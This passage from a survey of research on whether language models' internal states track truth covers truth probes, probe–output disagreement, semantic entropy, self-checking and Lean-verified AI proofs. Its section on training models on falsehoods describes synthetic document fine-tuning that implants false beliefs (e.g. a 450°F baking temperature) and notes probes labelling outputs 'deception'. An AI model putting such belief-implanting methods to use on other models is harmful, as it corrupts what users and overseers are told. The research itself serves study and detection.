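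The study tests whether a model can foresee its own mistakes, which is a narrower question than whether it represents truth. If two models both have a hidden state that marks "Burundi is south of Rwanda" as true, their agreement is not evidence against either one representing truth. But the study shows why predicting a model's errors from the question alone is poor evidence of a truth signal.

### Training a model on falsehoods

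*LUMOS* (2026) argues that studies of what models know rarely check what the models saw in training. Researchers can test whether a signal tracks truth or only the training text by adding false text to the training data and seeing whether the signal changes.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained false claims into language models with a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. One model writes tens of thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that take a false claim for granted. The researchers then continue training a second model on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text. In one case, the documents gave 450°F instead of 350°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake. The trained model then used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven.

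They ran two tests on the hidden states. In the first, they implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B and trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements about other topics. The implanted claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false. In the second, stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe on the implanted claims themselves to tell true from false, always leaving out the topic it would be tested on.

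| Kind of false claim | Example | Ordinary probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly fooled | Fooled by all five |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly fooled | Fooled by three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly fooled | Detected |
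| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not fooled | Detected |

The signal could therefore mark plausible falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. This is hard to explain if the signal tracks truth, because the facts themselves had not changed.

The failure of the blatant claims doesn't show that the signal tracks the world either, because a signal for what best fits everything the model has read would also resist them. The model's original training text must have contained an enormous amount of correct physics, which still outweighs 40,000 documents about inverse cubes. Such a signal would not resist a false report of an event after the cutoff, since nothing in the weights contradicts it.

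Even when the stricter probe detected a falsehood, the model may not have represented it as false. Slocum and colleagues found that this probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and that their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The ordinary probe also classified false claims as true when the researchers did no more than put a persuasive case for them in the prompt, but models given only a prompt often dropped the claim when challenged. A probe can therefore classify a statement as true because of what the model has just read, without any lasting change in the model.

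*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model trained on such documents may be role-playing, and that checking for an implanted belief requires the same methods as checking for any other belief. Behaviour alone does not settle whether a model holds a belief. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

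In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for signs of disbelief instead of using a truth probe. They translated the middle-layer hidden states of Qwen3-8B into words and measured how strongly "false", "wrong", "mistaken" and similar words appeared while the model was answering. When the prompt contained a false claim, these words appeared strongly in the original model. They hardly appeared in a model trained on documents asserting that claim, but they still appeared for other false claims. The training had therefore changed how the model processed one claim without removing its ability to register falsehood in general.

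They also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim inside a special tag. When they then put a new false claim in the tag, words for falsehood hardly appeared for that one either. With 10,000 claims in training, the model acted on new claims without mentioning the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. But it gave up these claims more easily under pressure than models trained on just one claim. The absence of words like "false" is therefore weak evidence of a firm belief, and training may also have made such words less likely to appear whether or not the model registered the claim as false.

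Training on one falsehood may also weaken the signal for unrelated statements. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, describes an experiment on Llama 3 8B that used only 40 test statements. A probe initially gave simple truths an average score of 0.90 and simple falsehoods 0.02. After training on documents claiming that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location, the scores were 0.70 and 0.03. Training on two kinds of harmless conversation left the gap almost unchanged, and the author attributes the narrowing to false training data. But training on ordinary mathematics problems also narrowed the gap, to 0.80 and 0.05, so unfamiliar material may be part of the cause.

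A real experiment has now come close to the imagined library that credits *The Origin of Species* to Wallace, though these models were trained on accurate text before the false documents. On this evidence, the signal follows what the training text as a whole supports. It can still help detect truth where that text is reliable, and it can mark a single false sentence as false if the rest of the text contradicts it.

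### When a probe and the output disagree

If hidden states carry a truth signal, they might contain correct answers that the model does not give. The simplest evidence is that probes are often more accurate than outputs. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on yes-no questions, science questions and factual claims. When the question was whether the musician Sting is a police officer, for example, the output favoured "yes" and the probe favoured "no".

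They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- **Confabulation.** The output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception".** The output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers keep the quotation marks because they do not claim that the model intends anything.
- **Heterogeneity.** The probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

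Only "deception" looks like a model outputting one answer while internally representing another, and it was common only on the factual claims. On these claims, GPT-J's output was right 50.4% of the time, about as good as guessing, and the probe was right 71.0% of the time, though it also made many mistakes of its own. On the science questions, the output scored 84.1%, the probe 88.6% and a weighted average of the two 90.5%, which shows that each had information the other lacked.

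A probe also has an unfair advantage because it trains on labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of examples, its output beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the factual claims, but trailed it by 1.7 points on the yes-no questions.

### Answers the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define "hidden knowledge" precisely enough to measure. For each question they collect right and wrong answers, score every answer by some method, and compute

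K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher average K than any score based on its output. The researchers asked the model about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it.

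The table shows three sets of scores for the answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", using Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Scores shown as 0 are only close to zero.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
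| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing an answer ranks the right one higher in three pairs, so K is 3/8. The probability of judging it "True" does so in five pairs, and the probe's score does so in all eight. A random ranking would also get all eight about once in 15 tries, so a single case is weak evidence. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than 0.5, which makes this closer to confabulation than to "deception" in Liu and colleagues' terms.

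Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, and it was 12.5% in a smaller test of Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept the people, companies and works in the probe's training questions separate from those in the test, so the probe could not simply have memorised the answers.

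For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A person may likewise recognise a name they can't recall. But the probe would help little in practice, because someone has to supply the missing answer. Using the probe to choose among answers the models produced raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

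A large gap can also come from reading the output badly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) had models judge whether answers were valid, and used the margin

margin = score for "YES" − score for "NO"

A model that outputs "YES" too often will accept many invalid answers even if its margins rank the valid ones higher, and moving the cut-off can correct this. In the study, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe improved on this by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. A misplaced cut-off can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' gap, since K depends only on ranking, but it may explain other cases in which a model seemed to have more knowledge than its answers showed.

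### How far the studies conflict

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) answer the question in their title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, with "mostly not". They calculated a difference-of-means direction from 50 labelled questions and used it to choose answers on multiple-choice tests. On each of three knowledge tests, this direction did worse than the best output method for all 12 models. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

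| | Gekhman and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three with 7 to 9 billion weights, and one with 32 billion | Twelve with 1.2 to 14.8 billion weights |
| Questions | Specific facts, with no options given | Multiple choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU |
| Reading of hidden states | Linear probe trained on questions about the same four relations | Difference of means from 50 questions |
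| Best output method | Probability of "True" for one answer at a time | Choosing a lettered option |
| Result | Hidden states ahead by 12.5% to 57% in K | Output ahead by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points |

The output method probably matters most. A model that chooses a letter can compare all the options before it answers, while Gekhman and colleagues' models had to judge each answer separately or write one without being given options. Armstrong and colleagues also tried cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option. Their direction did better than cloze scoring in 34 of the 36 cases, which agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding for the probability of writing an answer. Both results are consistent with a model that can use its information to choose among listed answers but often fails to produce the right one unaided.

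Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as knowledge beyond what any possible method of reading the model's output can detect, and they tried three methods. A better method might shrink the gap they found. But nobody has yet run both studies' methods on the same questions, and lettered options would show the model an answer it had failed to produce.

Probes can also beat the output on multiple-choice questions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes trained to identify the correct option were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers. The amount of training may explain part of the difference from Armstrong and colleagues' result, since 50 questions are very few for finding a direction among thousands of dimensions. With 200 questions, though, their direction was still 8.2 to 12.8 points behind the output.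 They also compared it with the best of several output methods, which is a harder standard than the answer a model generates.

The exception was TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, where the direction outperformed the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. The TruthfulQA direction was nearly at right angles to the directions from the three knowledge tests, which were similar to one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that on ordinary knowledge questions, the direction only reflects the answer the model is about to choose. On TruthfulQA it must be detecting something else, because the model is about to choose wrongly.

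A direction based on the answers alone, without the questions, kept 96% of that accuracy. This direction also worked on separate true and false statements without further training, which would be hard to explain if it detected only the cautious wording of TruthfulQA's correct answers. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that hidden states carry information about whether the answer's text is true, and that larger models' outputs come to match it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the direction no longer had any advantage. The model may have become better at using the signal, or it may have been trained on web pages that discuss TruthfulQA's questions, which have been public since 2021.

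## Checks a model can run on its own answers

A model cannot revise a token after generating it, but software can feed the finished answer back to the model for checking. Software can also submit the question again, examine the model's hidden states, or prompt the model to review its reasoning. These checks add no new information about the world, so they mainly catch errors that conflict with what the model has already learned or can work out.

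### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models with up to 52 billion weights answer questions about trivia, arithmetic and programming. They then showed each model the question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true, and recorded

P(True) = P("True" | question, proposed answer)

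When a model checks its answer, it can judge the complete sentence, so the model that gave the wrong location for the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine could still reject what it had written.

P(True) helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and mostly did so better in larger models. It was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples of the task, and less so without them. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they seem to have helped the models set their probabilities more than distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

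The models tended to rate their own answers as too plausible. They judged an answer more accurately when they were first shown several of their other answers to the same question. If DeepSeek-V3 were checked this way, the prompt would include all three of its guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday, at most one of which can be right.

Kadavath and colleagues note that a model in this set-up cannot distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied. P(True) is therefore the model's assessment of a claim, and gives no special insight into how the model produced that claim. They also trained an extra output, P(IK) (for "I know"), to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, P(IK) worked to some extent on arithmetic and code, but was poorly calibrated there. It also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer.

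Smaller models can be very bad at judging their own answers. In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried the same check on Llama 2 7B, counting a P(True) above 0.5 as approval. On trivia questions, the model's verdicts were right only 30.7% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have been more accurate. A classifier trained on the model's internal states was right 76.9% of the time. Beigi and colleagues attribute the model's poor verdicts to circular reasoning, in which it builds on its first mistake when it judges the answer.

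Researchers now often let a model reason in writing before it scores a claim. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* with three open models of up to 8 billion parameters, giving each model ten examples. The scores had an average AUROC of 0.72 across nine sets of claims. GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, reached 0.84.

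A model's stated confidence is most useful when the model has some grounds for doubt. It is poor at revealing errors the model has learned as facts, such as outdated answers.

### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time. Sebastian Farquhar, who had earlier shown that CCS can find properties other than truth, used this in a 2024 *Nature* paper with colleagues at Oxford, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method has three steps:

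1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

In its simplest version, the measure is

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

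| Ten samples | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five meanings, two samples each | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.61 nats |
| One meaning nine times, another once | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.33 nats |
| The same wrong answer ten times | −1 ln 1 | 0 nats |

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. If a model names Paris in ten differently worded sentences, counting each sentence as a separate answer gives an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Grouping the sentences by meaning gives an entropy of zero, because all ten give the same answer.

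An entropy of 1.61 is a clear warning, because at least eight of the ten answers must be wrong if the question has only one right answer. At 0.33, the model strongly prefers one answer, but that answer may still be wrong. A model that gave Obama's birthplace as Chicago nine times and Honolulu once would have the same entropy as one that did the reverse.

Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes consistently. If a model names Keir Starmer as prime minister in all ten answers after he has left office, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar acknowledged this limitation and said that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic ones.

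Semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, such as the guesses about rare facts that Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts. It was never meant to detect every false statement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford research group OATML, explains that "hallucination" now covers almost every way of being wrong, and that these errors need not share a mechanism. The safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree is a crude version of semantic entropy.

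Sampling ten answers takes much more computation than sampling one. According to The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations*, an Oxford team developed a follow-up called semantic entropy probes that needs less computation. These estimate the entropy from the model's hidden states, without generating the extra answers. But even a perfect probe would assign zero entropy to an error the model makes consistently, because it measures how much the answers vary, not whether they are true.

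### Reading the hidden states of a single claim

Resampling is also impossible when there is no question to repeat, as with a sentence copied from a web page. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore compared 18 methods that score a claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", from its text alone. They tested the methods with Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. The nine sets of claims included simple statements about cities, claims that human fact-checkers had investigated, and sentences from long answers by language models.

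Their own method, INTRA (short for "intrinsic truthfulness assessment"), combines hidden states from several tokens and layers:

1. In each layer of the middle third of the model, it averages the hidden states of the claim's tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that its training marked as informative.
2. A linear probe turns each layer's average into a probability p that the claim is true.
3. A second, simple model puts these probabilities on a common scale and adds them up with different weights.

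For Llama, which has 32 layers, the middle third is layers 11 to 22, and the final score is

score = β₁₁ q(p₁₁) + β₁₂ q(p₁₂) + … + β₂₂ q(p₂₂) + b

where q is the rescaling and training sets the weights β and the constant b. Unlike many earlier probes, INTRA therefore does not depend on picking the right token and layer in advance.

Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA on claims about people and things of varying popularity, made from Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions. They tested it on other claims of this kind and on eight datasets not used in training. The table compares its AUROC with that of other methods. In the last row, the model was also given five Google search snippets before it stated its score.

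| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Stated score | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| Probability of the claim's text | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.688 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.654 | 0.680 |
| Difference of means | 0.714 | 0.587 | 0.733 | 0.678 |
| CCS | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.731 | 0.657 |
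| Stated score with search | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

Of the no-search methods tested on all three models, INTRA had the highest average, but it matched search only on Llama. It may have done best there because Llama wrote INTRA's training claims. On Phi-4-mini, two much simpler methods beat it. On a second measure, which depends more on avoiding false alarms, INTRA averaged 0.690 and search 0.689. INTRA took about a twentieth of the computing time that search did.

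The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. GPT-4.1 reached 0.84 without search, higher than any of the small models reached with search. This is presumably because GPT-4.1 has stored more facts, although a better search than one returning five snippets might have closed the gap. The language of the claims also mattered. On Portuguese claims, the best of five methods reached only 0.59, and the models refused to give a stated score for up to 58% of claims in languages other than English.

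INTRA could in principle catch an error that the model repeats in every answer, since it doesn't depend on the answers varying. It can do so only if the model's hidden states mark the claim as false. They usually won't for an outdated fact, because the claim agrees with what the model learned. INTRA's weights also come from training on claims that other software had labelled true or false, so it is not entirely the model's own check.

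### Going over the reasoning again

A wrong answer may come from a faulty reasoning step instead of a missing fact, and a model can reread its work to look for one. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their performance sometimes dropped when they tried. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Kamoi and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion.

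Reviewing an answer can make things worse because the model may "correct" an answer that was right. If a is the model's accuracy before the review, the change in accuracy is

change = (1 − a) × share of wrong answers fixed − a × share of right answers spoiled

If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and its review fixes a quarter of the 20 wrong answers but spoils a tenth of the 80 right ones, it gains 5 and loses 8. The more accurate the model, the smaller the share of right answers its review can spoil before accuracy falls. At 95% accuracy, a review that fixes a quarter of the errors lowers accuracy if it spoils more than about 1.3% of the right answers. Reliable outside feedback helps because it identifies the answers the model should leave alone.

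Developers have since trained reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer and can abandon a bad start. This reasoning can also help a model use facts it has stored but would otherwise fail to use, as it did for three of the four models that Hu and colleagues tested on pairs of scientists.

On research problems, people at first had to find the models' mistakes. Willison (2025) reproduces computer scientist Scott Aaronson's account of working with GPT-5 on a proof in September 2025. Over several rounds, the model gave a wrong argument, Aaronson explained how he knew it was wrong, and the model responded with something better.

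By late 2026, AI systems needed much less help. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Khanna, Putterman and Song had just published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, which solved a decades-old open problem. The three researchers credit OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with all the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified.

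Models still miss some errors in their own answers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the program, OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Whatever checking the AI had done missed the error, though rereading should catch a mistake of that kind.

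### What a model can derive and what someone has to observe

Rechecking works best when the answer follows from rules the model already has. To test whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13, a model can multiply 13 by 4 and check whether the result is 52. This check doesn't depend on the model's ability to judge its own reliability. That matters in mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's hidden states gave it no advantage in predicting its own mistakes.

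Derivation can also establish truths that appear nowhere in the training text. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

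For larger grids, the determinant and the permanent are still sums of the same products, differing only in the signs. Written out in full, each sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms for a 20 × 20 grid. The determinant has a shortcut that needs far fewer steps. The conjecture was that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the grid's size, n.

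As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

2^(c (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c, with logarithms to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the total eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

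The theorem covers every possible method and grids of every size, so no experiment could have settled it. Most experts already believed the conjecture, so a model could have learned from its training text that VP ≠ VNP was probably true. But nobody had written down a proof, so the model had to find one.

### Who checked the proof

张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Lean then checked that each step of the translation followed from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps, so the model did not have to judge the final proof alone. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that the Lean code is about 73,000 lines long. Aaronson considers Lean's certification well beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a published paper.

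Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one people intended. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The code also allows zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A different mistake could produce a true, easily proved statement that is not the intended theorem, so someone has to compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper.

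A proof in Lean also doesn't guarantee that the argument in the paper is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI may change the argument while translating it into Lean, and that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument. But if the Lean code states the right theorem, the theorem is proved even if the paper's argument is different.

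The checker is external to the model, but using it is not retrieval. Lean applies fixed rules to what the model has written, rather than looking up whether VP ≠ VNP is true. A model that gets an error message can then revise the faulty step. Models in the early studies of self-correction lacked this kind of outside feedback.

A model can't determine who won yesterday's election by reasoning alone, because people could have voted differently without contradicting any axiom. Reasoning can expose some false reports, such as one whose vote shares add up to 107%, but an invented result whose shares add up to 100% will pass. Reasoning from a false belief can also produce more false beliefs. A model that still takes Keir Starmer to be prime minister after he has left office can validly conclude that he appoints the cabinet, and be wrong. Lean could certify that a candidate with 21,000 votes beat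 one with 19,000, but someone would still have to count the ballots and give the model the totals.
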